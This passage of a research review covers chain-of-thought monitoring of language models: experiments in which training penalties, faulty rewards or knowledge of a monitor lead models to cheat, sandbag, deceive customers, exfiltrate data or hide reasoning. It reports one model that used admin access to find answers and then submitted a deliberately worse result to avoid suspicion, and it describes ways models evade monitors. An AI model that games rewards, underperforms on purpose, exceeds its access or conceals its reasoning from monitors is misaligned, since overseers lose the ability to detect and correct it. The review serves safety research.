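| Puzzle whose answer is stored in a script | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the script, with answers still nearly always correct | Spillover gone, reward still high |
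| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | Expanded derivative vanishes | Most of it returns, at the same reward |
| Questions with the answer in a hint | Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still uses the hint | Mentions return, but reward is close to zero |

The polynomial environment is a poor example of obfuscation because a model can factor a derivative with the product rule without writing out the expanded form. The prompt included worked examples of that method, though the model ignored them before training. A reader objected that if the expanded derivative is the bad behaviour, the penalty had removed it and left nothing to hide. One of the researchers agreed that the environment shows a large change in the reasoning rather than obfuscation.

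The hint environment is a cleaner case because the researchers chose the correct answer at random and a model could get it only from the hint. Drori and colleagues say the model obfuscated by leaving out steps it didn't need to write, or by claiming to have used one method when it had plainly used another. They add that their results don't contradict earlier evidence that models seem not to obfuscate when a task requires the CoT.

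The researchers produced the spillover easily, without searching for suitable environments or penalties. Whenever the model learned both to do the task and to keep its output clean, the monitor also found less in the CoT. The researchers recommend that developers who cite CoT monitoring in a safety case explain what they did about spillover.

### Separate models and separate rewards

Each remedy removes one of the two routes. Mind & face, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo first proposed, uses one model to write the CoT and another to write the output. The term r_out g_out then changes only the second model's weights. Reward targeting deletes the term r_out g_CoT, which leaves

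r_task g_CoT + (r_task + r_out) g_out

With both in place, the model that writes the reasoning learns only from whether the answer was correct.

In a puzzle about which objects set off a detector, the researchers penalised the word "detector" in the output. Mind & face, which uses two models, sometimes kept the word in the CoT when used alone, but the results varied a great deal between runs. The researchers took this as some evidence that the penalty was also affecting the CoT by the other route.

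Running two models takes more computing, though at most twice as much. The first unoptimised runs took 30% longer. A smaller model could probably write the output, since that is the easier job.

In the hint environment, each remedy kept the hint visible to the monitor but lowered the reward, and combining them brought the reward almost to zero. The abstract of the ICLR paper claims a "Pareto improvement", meaning better monitorability with no loss of task performance. The results support this in only two of the three environments, and the summary limits the claim to those two.

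### Tasks that the model never trained on

In 2026, another group tested whether a model that learns to obfuscate on some tasks will do so on others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with extra information. The instructions told the models to ignore it, but the reward paid them for using it. The group adapted four datasets:

- general-knowledge questions with leaked grader's scores that favour a wrong answer
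- factual questions in which the user first states a belief, and agreeing with it pays
- choices between programs, in which an incorrect one passes a leaked set of narrow tests
- dilemmas in which the morally corrupt option benefits the user

Each run trained on three of these datasets, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and held out the fourth. A language model penalised any sign of the cheating in the CoT in some runs, and only in the summary that followed it in others. The researchers then tested the models on the held-out dataset and on medical questions, which no run had trained on, in which the user has a false and dangerous belief.

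Obfuscation carried over to both tests. With the penalty on the chain of thought, the models kept cheating on unfamiliar tasks and the monitor flagged almost none of it. The same happened when the penalty applied only to the summary. In one medical case, a model trained with the summary penalty claimed to be unsure about basic first aid for a burn, then recommended essential oils, as the user wanted.

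The researchers trained with four random seeds and plotted the clearest examples of transfer, so the graphs show that transfer can happen but not how often. The extra information was also between special tags during training, and a model might have learned a rule about the tags. To check this, the researchers wrote the information into the questions as ordinary prose and tested Qwen3-8B models trained with the CoT penalty. Obfuscation still transferred to the held-out programs and leaked scores, though less strongly. It didn't transfer to the user's beliefs, and the runs that held out the dilemmas diverged. The penalty on summaries was also stricter than the one on CoTs, so the experiment can't show which kind of penalty makes obfuscation spread further.

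Some of the obfuscated CoTs feigned confusion and reached the rewarded answer by an apparent guess, some rambled about the wording of the prompt, and some looked like normal reasoning but never mentioned the extra information. None of them used a code. The model only had to read the leaked scores to pick the highest-scoring option, and the researchers note that their tasks don't need a CoT.

Skaf and colleagues found that substitution spreads from some names to names in general. A habit of not mentioning cheating spreads more widely, perhaps because it is so simple. A substitute for a name has to serve the same function in the new story, whereas leaving out the cheating works the same way on every task where the model can cheat without writing out its reasoning. Feigned confusion is a more serious problem for a monitor than omission because it presents the cheating as an honest mistake.

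### Falling accuracy with no penalty at all

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained Qwen models with seven billion parameters in three environments that allowed cheating, first with no penalty on either the reasoning or the output:

- MBPP, a set of short Python problems, where the reward depended on two visible tests and the researchers withheld a third
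- BigMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, where any negative number earned as much as the correct answer
- Lean4, where the model translated theorems into a formal language and earned the reward for anything that compiled, even an empty statement

A monitor read the prompt and the CoT and judged whether the model was cheating. When the models were trained on the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in BigMath and Lean4. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw.

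When the researchers added a reward for CoTs that the monitor judged honest, the monitor's accuracy fell further in all three environments. The MBPP model cheated less for about 400 steps, then returned to cheating once its CoTs could get past the monitor. This resembles OpenAI's result on a small scale. The researchers gave the models some help finding the cheats, by hinting at the negative-number trick in the prompt and fine-tuning the MBPP model on a few examples of cheating, but no such help with concealing them.

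The update equation suggests why a CoT can become uninformative even when nobody penalises it. Without r_out, every CoT before a successful cheat earns the same reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages mentioning the cheat. In BigMath, a negative number succeeds whatever the CoT says. The CoT can therefore remain an attempt at the question, much as it was before training, while the answer stops depending on it.

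The evidence here also suggests that the CoTs omit reasoning. A judge model scored the final CoTs from 0 to 4 for legibility (how well a person could follow them) and coverage (how completely they accounted for the answer). Legibility stayed above 3.9 in every case. Under the task reward alone, coverage was 0.81 in MBPP, 2.13 in BigMath and 0.98 in Lean4.

However, a developer who tracks only coverage can mistake worse monitoring for an improvement. Adding the monitor's reward raised coverage to 1.67 in MBPP and 3.27 in BigMath, but the monitor became worse at spotting cheats. The models were writing fuller accounts that revealed less about the cheating.

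Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the CoT and Y whether the model cheated. Compared with reading the prompt alone, reading the CoT as well can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most

√(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the *mutual information*, the amount by which the CoT reduces uncertainty about the cheating once the prompt is known. If it is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points, and if it is zero, even the most capable monitor gains nothing. A high value is no guarantee of success, because a real monitor may be unable to read the information, as with a code.

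### Rewards that contradict the instructions

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a similar effect in newer and mostly larger models: OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. On each of three tasks, they trained one copy of a model with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that contradicted them, without penalising the reasoning in either case.

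The first kind of copy behaved in the unwanted way 5% of the time on average and the second kind 87% of the time. A strong monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged just 18% of those cases. The table averages the three models trained on the faulty reward:

| Task | What the faulty reward paid for | Cheating after training (%) | Monitor's score | Cheating by an untrained model given the same CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
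| Long answers | Exceeding the word limit in the prompt | 100 | 0.32 | 90 |
| Judging two equally good responses | Favouring the one from Google's Gemini | 98 | 0.02 | 82 |
| Coding | Passing some tests but failing at least one | 62 | 0.17 | 30 |

The score is the share of CoTs from models trained on the faulty reward that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of CoTs from models trained on the correct reward that it does not flag. A perfect monitor would score 1. Flagging CoTs by coin toss would score 0.25, which is better than the monitor's average of 0.17.

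The last column comes from a test of what the CoTs contain. Yan and Hewitt gave each trained model's CoT to the original model, which had never learned to cheat, and let it write the output. On the length task, the original model then exceeded the limit 90% of the time. The researchers had set the limit so that only about 10% of responses would have exceeded it before training. In the CoTs, the trained model talked about staying within the limit, but it also listed so many topics that a long answer was bound to follow. So the output depended on the reasoning, which was in ordinary English that the original model could act on. A paraphrase test would find no code in it, and the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

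On the judging task, the CoT often ended with the scores, and the original model copied them. The preference for Gemini that had produced those scores rarely appeared in the CoTs. On the coding task, the original model cheated much less than the trained ones, so most of what produced the faulty programs was probably not in the CoTs. In some runs, the gpt-oss models' CoTs had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code".

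Obfuscation did not require the prompt to directly contradict the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept the reward for long answers, the monitor's average score on that task fell from 0.32 to 0.23, although the score for gpt-oss-120b rose.

These rewards are still extreme. No developer would deliberately reward a model for failing a test, and a typical flawed reward function still rewards honest work most of the time. It is also debatable whether a model that has learned to write too much is hiding anything, since its reasoning counts as obfuscated but its training did not reward concealment.

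Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what it is being rewarded for. A language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and proposes a description of the reward, such as that it favours Gemini's response regardless of quality. Training then restarts with this description in half the prompts, and the model learns to write the same kind of reasoning when the description is absent. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The models still cheated 79% of the time, and the monitor raised more false alarms about correctly trained models on the judging task. The description may be more useful than the retraining, because a developer who reads it can fix the reward.

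### Traces in the activations

If a model leaves a thought out of its text, a monitor may still find it in the activations. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026) tests this on open models trained with a task reward and a monitor's reward together. The researchers used MBPP, where an honest solution exists, and the largest-island puzzle, where only cheating is rewarded. In both, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

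The researchers then applied *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, at the positions where the model was writing its CoT. The probes still detected a high proportion of the cheats after the text monitor no longer did. When a model cheated, its activations during the reasoning also became less closely related to its activations during the answer.

This is consistent with internalised reasoning but doesn't establish it. The probes show that information about the cheat was present while the model wrote, but not that the model was reasoning with it. A decision to copy an answer could leave the same trace. Developers also can't rely on probes to keep working. Other work at the same conference found that reinforcement learning can shift a model's activations until a deception detector no longer responds to them, whether or not the training penalises detection.

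### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by rewarding the connection between a CoT and its output. For each question, the model writes 16 CoTs, each with an output. The added reward for an output o written after CoT z is based on

log π(o | x, z) − log [average of π(o | x, z_k) over all 16 CoTs]

which they divide by the length of the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.097 and the difference is about 2.1 before that division. A model that answers "−1" whatever it has written gets zero. The method needs no labels that say which outputs were cheats.

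Even with the monitor's reward still in place, the MBPP model stopped cheating and the BigMath model never started. Cheating in Lean4 fell but did not disappear.

A harder test showed a weakness in this reward. Anwar and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to solve simple equations and also rewarded it when the monitor predicted that it would get them wrong. The model omitted steps from its working. This fooled the monitor, but accuracy fell from nearly 100% to almost 60%, because the model couldn't reliably do the missing steps in its activations. The researchers then added the reward for informative CoTs, with mixed results over five runs:

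- In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and showed all its working.
- In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it ignored in its final answer.
- In one, its reasoning became unreadable to the monitor and it failed at the equations.

In the last of these runs, the researchers instructed the monitor to accept incomplete working, so leaving out steps no longer helped the model. It turned to something like a code only then, and the code didn't work. In Skaf and colleagues' coin puzzle, too, a code appeared only after a penalty on brevity was added. The added reward can't discourage codes by itself, because it measures how informative a CoT is to the model that wrote it.

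In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by adding a constraint that penalises changes in which outputs follow a given CoT. This discourages the model from giving old words a new private meaning. They used the constraint to repair models whose CoTs had already deteriorated, including gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to reason more briefly. That training had lowered its monitorability on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

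Another was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to cheat on MBPP and fool its monitor:

| Version | Cheats (% of outputs) | Correct solutions (% of outputs) | Cheats caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Repaired without the constraint | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Repaired with the constraint | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Without the constraint, the model rarely cheated but also rarely solved the problem, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of its other outputs. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all outputs to about 17% with the constraint, mostly because the model cheated less. When it still cheated, the monitor missed it more than half the time.

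## Whether frontier models can encode their reasoning

The models in the last section's experiments got past their monitors mostly by leaving information out. Frontier models might also be able to encode their reasoning. Of the two models that Schulz and colleagues trained, the larger quickly learned a code that the smaller one failed to learn.

Whether frontier models can encode their reasoning involves three questions: whether a model can solve a problem through text that looks innocent to a monitor, whether it can change the form of its reasoning when told to, and whether any model already encodes its reasoning without being asked. Changing the form on request would help with disguise but isn't disguise in itself. By September 2026, OpenAI's newest models could control the look of their reasoning far better than earlier ones, but no test had shown them hiding a long calculation in it.

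### Hiding a calculation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a direct test of this ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September, a software-engineering task and a secret mathematics problem. Astra had to solve the problem while doing the task and hide the numeric answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. A monitor checked both the CoT and the actions, because a model could also do the calculation with its tools.

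Neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve the problems without being noticed. Sol almost always failed on some problems that it usually solves when they are its only task. Astra solved those problems, but a monitor that saw everything and looked for any irrelevant mathematics caught it every time.

OpenAI concludes in the system card that Astra cannot reason steganographically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, makes the weaker claim that the company has "not seen evidence" of such reasoning. The weaker claim fits the experiment better. OpenAI asked the models to hide their work but didn't train them to do it, whereas the large model of Schulz and colleagues mastered its code only after some training. The monitor was also set up to look for a particular kind of side task, and a general-purpose monitor might have missed some of what it caught.

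Hiding a finished message is easier than reasoning in code, because the message has to be written only once. To reason in code, a model has to read each hidden step back and work out the next one from it. In SHADE-Arena, a test that pairs an ordinary task with a harmful secret one, both models smuggled the same confidential financial figures out of a company. Sol hid them in acrostics, image metadata and captions. Astra usually put them in invisible comments on a web page, written in hexadecimal or Base64, which a monitor can spot easily. Astra is the more capable model and controls its CoT better, so neither quality guarantees skill at hiding messages.

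### What a model must write and what it tends to write

The secret mathematics problem tests what Korbak and colleagues call necessity. Monitors also benefit from propensity, a model's tendency to think aloud when it doesn't need to.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited set of partners in April, contains a good example of propensity. The model had to train a predictor and submit its predictions. It used administrator access to find the correct answers, then compared several ways of exploiting them. It wrote that an error close to zero "would look suspicious if anyone checks" and submitted a version with a larger error. The model could have chosen that version without writing down its motive, and the researcher who reviewed the transcript could not then have seen the motive.

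Encoding is one way for a model to avoid writing readable reasoning on hard problems, but a model that can do more of the reasoning in its activations has less need for it. The AI Security Institute tested Sol and Astra on competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning, rating each problem's difficulty as a length of time. Sol had a 50% success rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes, and Astra on problems rated at 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

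OpenAI takes the failure on secret mathematics to mean that Astra can probably evade monitors only when its misbehaviour doesn't require a CoT. This limit is real, but it changes with each model. If the institute's estimate is roughly right, Astra can solve many problems without the written reasoning that Sol needed.

A network's design can also reduce how much of its reasoning a model needs to write out. In a looped transformer, information passes through the same layers several times before the model produces a token, which allows more steps that build on one another between tokens. OpenAI's use of this design in Astra alarmed several AI safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026). They feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

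### Following instructions about the reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure CoT controllability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords, writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its CoTs that follow the instruction.

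OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that those at the frontier when it published followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the highest score in the full study was 36.1%, from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so they could generally understand such requests. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, remarked on the mistake and then used it four more times.

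Larger open models scored somewhat higher. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer, and they fell by more than a factor of ten during the reinforcement learning of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI found these results reassuring, though it acknowledged that nobody knew why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

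They didn't stay low for long:

| Model | Length of CoT | Instructions followed (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9 | OpenAI |

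The first two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest, because 10,000 characters is roughly 2,500 tokens and a longer CoT gives a model more chances to slip. The last three rows compare CoTs of similar length and show a steep rise. The AI Security Institute also found an increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

Two of OpenAI's examples show that controlling a CoT can mean quite different things. In one, Astra had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It wrote out a correct derivation in that style, which looks odd but is easy to read. In the other, it had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. Its CoT described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and its answer was correct. A monitor would learn nothing about the answer from that CoT. But the CoT probably didn't encode any reasoning, since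 a model can recall a fact without writing anything down.

In Astra, controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened in OLMo. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that no significant part of the training graded the CoT directly, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the difference. It found that controllability rose together with the ability to work without a CoT. A possible explanation is that a model that depends less on its CoT is freer to write whatever the user requests there, but the correlation doesn't establish this.

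### Learning that a monitor exists

CoT-Control measures how well models follow instructions about their CoTs, but a model that can write in lowercase on request won't necessarily hide a plan. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested whether models with more control over their CoTs are also better at concealment when they aren't told to conceal anything.

The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented documents that describe some fact or behaviour. They first trained each of eight models to adopt a bad behaviour, such as hiding known product defects from customers, and then made two copies of each. The control copy was trained on more documents about the behaviour. The *monitor-aware* copy was trained on the same number of documents about a CoT monitor that looks for signs of the behaviour and has offending models shut down. Neither copy's training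 documents included any examples of a CoT.

All eight monitor-aware models deceived customers without detection more often than their controls. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of the cases in which the product had a defect. The breakdown over all its responses, including those about sound products, shows what changed:

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Deceived and caught (%) | Deceived and not caught (%) | Deceived when not allowed to reason (%) |
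|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.7 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Monitor-aware | 12.0 | 25.7 | 16.6 |

The monitor-aware model deceived customers slightly less often, but the monitor missed most of its deception. If the model had stopped using its CoT, its undetected deception should have been no higher than the 16.6% it reached without reasoning. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model deceive, even when the monitor found no sign of deception in it.

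This comes closer to encoded reasoning than anything in Astra's tests, but the text was ordinary English. The model replaced thoughts about the defect with general reflections on what to tell the customer. A second model judged that 93.8% of the control's CoTs could not have been written about a sound product, compared with 38.4% for the monitor-aware model. Such vague reflections might steer the model towards a deceptive answer without containing hidden facts. Only a paraphrase test could show whether the exact words mattered.

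The effect was weaker when the model had more work to do. In another task, gpt-oss-120b had to construct a complete command for stealing a password or similar credential. Detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where it carried out the theft, and by 22.5% on the other turns, where it didn't need to mention the theft. A model that knows about a monitor can leave out unnecessary reasoning, but it still has to write out the steps it needs. Haskins and colleagues connect this difference to a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that CoTs become more faithful as the task depends more on the reasoning.

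Across the eight models, those that scored higher on ten tests of CoT controllability tended to show a larger drop in detection (r = 0.80, p = 0.017). When the researchers left out three tests that concerned only the characters on the page, such as capitalisation, the correlation rose to 0.90. With only eight models, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Controllability is therefore probably related to concealment, but the correlation can't be used to predict how well a particular new model would hide its reasoning.

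Haskins and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on programming problems that had a loophole, and penalised it when a monitor flagged reasoning about rewriting the tests. Monitor-aware copies learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than controls, averaged over five runs. Ordinary training text now includes much discussion of CoT monitoring, so a frontier model could start with some of the same knowledge. However, the invented documents were far more concentrated than ordinary training text, and the monitors were simpler than those developers use.

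It also isn't clear what the models learned. They may have connected the facts about monitoring to their own situation, or may only have learned to avoid the concepts the documents mentioned. One reader proposed a third explanation for the product-defect task, whose setting included a rule against revealing internal information to outsiders. A model that had learned that outsiders read its CoT might have applied the rule to the CoT too.

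### Looking for a code in Mythos Preview

A model could also develop a code during normal training without being asked to. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for this with a variation on the paraphrase test that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023. The result is more interesting than that of a routine check because Anthropic had inadvertently influenced the model's reasoning during training.

Anthropic took 9,000 mathematics transcripts from a late stage of the model's reinforcement learning and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, paraphrase the reasoning. It then fine-tuned two copies of the base model, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning, one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases. Both copies took the same mathematics test, with 16 attempts at each question.

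If Mythos Preview kept useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, only the first copy could learn to do the same. Anthropic gives the example of a model that writes a bulleted list to store one value and a numbered list to store another, then later checks the list's format. The two copies performed very similarly, so Anthropic concluded that most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning is probably understandable to people.

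Lanham and colleagues interrupted a model and made it continue from someone else's wording. Anthropic's version avoids this because each retrained copy writes its own reasoning from start to finish. But it can detect a code only if the base model can learn that code from 9,000 examples. A code that developed over long reinforcement learning might be too difficult to learn by imitation. Both copies would then do equally well without it, and the test would wrongly suggest that no code existed. Fine-tuning on whole-passage codes gave poor results in *StegoBench*, which is some reason to worry about this.

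The test would also miss several other kinds of code:

- A message in the choice of example or the order of the argument could survive Claude Sonnet 4's rewording, and both copies could then learn it.
- A code that the model uses only when it has something to hide would probably not appear in mathematics problems solved without tools.
- A code that developed after Anthropic took the transcripts would be missing from them. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because most of the reinforcement learning was over by then and it expects codes to emerge gradually.

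The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't use a code that makes it better at mathematics and that rewording would destroy. That seems to be the kind of code outcome-based training is most likely to produce, because it would directly raise the reward. Anthropic warns that although the model probably doesn't use a code, it may not write down everything a monitor would want to know.

Later system cards don't appear to repeat the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, lists evaluations of controllability and monitorability but none of encoded content. It reports that the reasoning had become denser, more jargon-heavy and harder to interpret, which would have been a good reason to repeat the paraphrase test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no such test either. It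 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling its reasoning and completing secret side tasks, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The side tasks show more clearly how such a model gets past a monitor. On SHADE-Arena, with its reasoning visible, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task undetected in 16% to 17% of attempts. The rate was almost the same whether Anthropic turned the reasoning off or set it to maximum effort, and even at maximum effort the model wrote very little. In a test on real Linux machines, it went undetected more often without reasoning (about 22%) than with it (13%). The most effective prompts included a warning that a reviewer would read everything, a ban on mentioning the side task and a short fixed format for each turn. Mythos 5.1 therefore succeeded more by writing little than by disguising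 long reasoning.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The results so far concern particular skills. OpenAI also measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's CoT in general, using a set of evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In each evaluation, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did.

The right answer to that question is hard to know, since nobody can look inside the model and see its reasons. Guan and colleagues address this with three kinds of evaluation. *Intervention* evaluations add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify the route the model took. *Outcome-property*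 evaluations use a property of the result that can be checked. For example, if a coding task is impossible and its tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this.

The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

As in Yan and Hewitt's score, TPR is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

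OpenAI chose this product because models misbehave at different rates. If a monitor catches 99% of cheats and clears 99% of honest work, its F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) is 0.99 when half of the outputs are cheats but only about 0.66 when one in a hundred is. The product is 0.98 in both cases. With F1, a model could therefore seem to become less monitorable just by cheating less.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a further flaw in intervention evaluations. OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and keeps the problems on which the hint seems to have had an effect. Some of these apparent effects are luck, and a monitor can't find the influence of a hint that had none. The corrected method uses 18 samples of each kind to choose the problems and the other 12 to compute the score. A problem qualifies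 only if the effect exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. If the hinted answer appears 6 times out of 18 without the hint and 14 times with it, the difference is 0.44 against a threshold of about 0.29, so OpenAI keeps the problem. If the answer appears only 9 times with the hint, the difference is 0.17 against a threshold of about 0.32, so OpenAI drops it.

This correction changed an important result. Monitorability had seemed to fall during one frontier training run, on a test where the prompt gave the model a reason to underperform. But the model had largely stopped underperforming, so the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for motives. A falling score therefore does not always indicate concealment.

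Apart from that, the 2025 results were encouraging. Longer CoTs were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not materially reduce monitorability. Guan and colleagues also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often match a larger model's performance while being much easier to monitor, though it used more compute.

### Astra's decline

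OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its CoT. On the evaluations above, a monitor that read only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, and a monitor that read everything usually did worse too. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra, but partly because the evaluations had flaws and Astra hid the financial figures clumsily.

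Most of the decline came from short CoTs. At the same effort setting, Astra writes less than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared CoTs of the same length, the gap narrowed, and for longer CoTs it nearly disappeared on some tasks. OpenAI describes this as a loss of both propensity and necessity.

On a few tasks, length doesn't explain the difference. When a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, the CoT often gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, whereas Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider the milder wording proof of deliberate obfuscation, but such wording makes a monitor's job harder even when the reasoning isn't encoded and no step is missing.

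OpenAI also tested how Astra responds to learning about a monitor. It told the model to attack a decoy system that held a planted secret. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor reading only the CoT caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that such a monitor was present, but didn't ask Astra to avoid it. Astra wrote much less, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, and some successful attacks had no CoT. A monitor that could see the actions still caught all of them.

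This is the closest thing in the system card to unprompted concealment, although OpenAI had told Astra to carry out the attack. Astra responded to the monitor by falling silent, but it didn't always do so. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, the monitor caught it about as often as before.

Explicit instructions to avoid detection made a much larger difference. With those instructions, a monitor designed to spot deliberate underperformance caught less than 11% of Astra's intentional mistakes on that test, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

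However, some of that weakness lies in the monitoring. The first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes on the multiple-choice test, including Sol's, even though the specialised monitor detected Sol's from its CoTs nearly every time.

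## Frontier models whose reasoning was graded by accident

OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's training had graded the CoT directly, but developers have been wrong about this before. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that graders had been reading the reasoning of recent models by mistake. These accidents tested CoT grading at frontier scale, but most had no comparison run to show what the grading changed.

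### The policy against grading the reasoning

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers only to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026, proposing that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* paraphrases one of its guidelines as saying that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The blogger thezvi lists this guideline as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

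The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

Anthropic uses looser wording in the system card for Mythos Preview, writing that "we generally do not incentivize reasoning to appear in any particular way". In the same sentence, it mentions an incident in which it had inadvertently created such an incentive.

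If a grader receives the CoT but the CoT doesn't affect the score, the developer has broken OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's, because the setup creates no incentive to change the CoT. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because a developer can check what text reaches the grader, whereas finding out whether that text affected the score requires an experiment.

Not every developer follows either rule. DeepSeek-AI, for example, deliberately scored R1's reasoning.

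### Anthropic's three lapses

Anthropic disclosed the largest of its lapses in April 2026, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed the model's CoT to the reward function in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

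An earlier error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to grading. It affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, but these were concentrated near the end of training, which left little further training to reverse any effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after finding this error.

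Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research thinks the 8% error would have been easy to find. Someone could have read exactly what the reward function received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. The chance of seeing at least one exposed CoT would have been

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

as long as the reader knew that exposed reasoning was a problem. For the rarer error, the same audit would have had about a 1% chance. An automated check could cover far more episodes by altering the CoT, leaving everything else alone and testing whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

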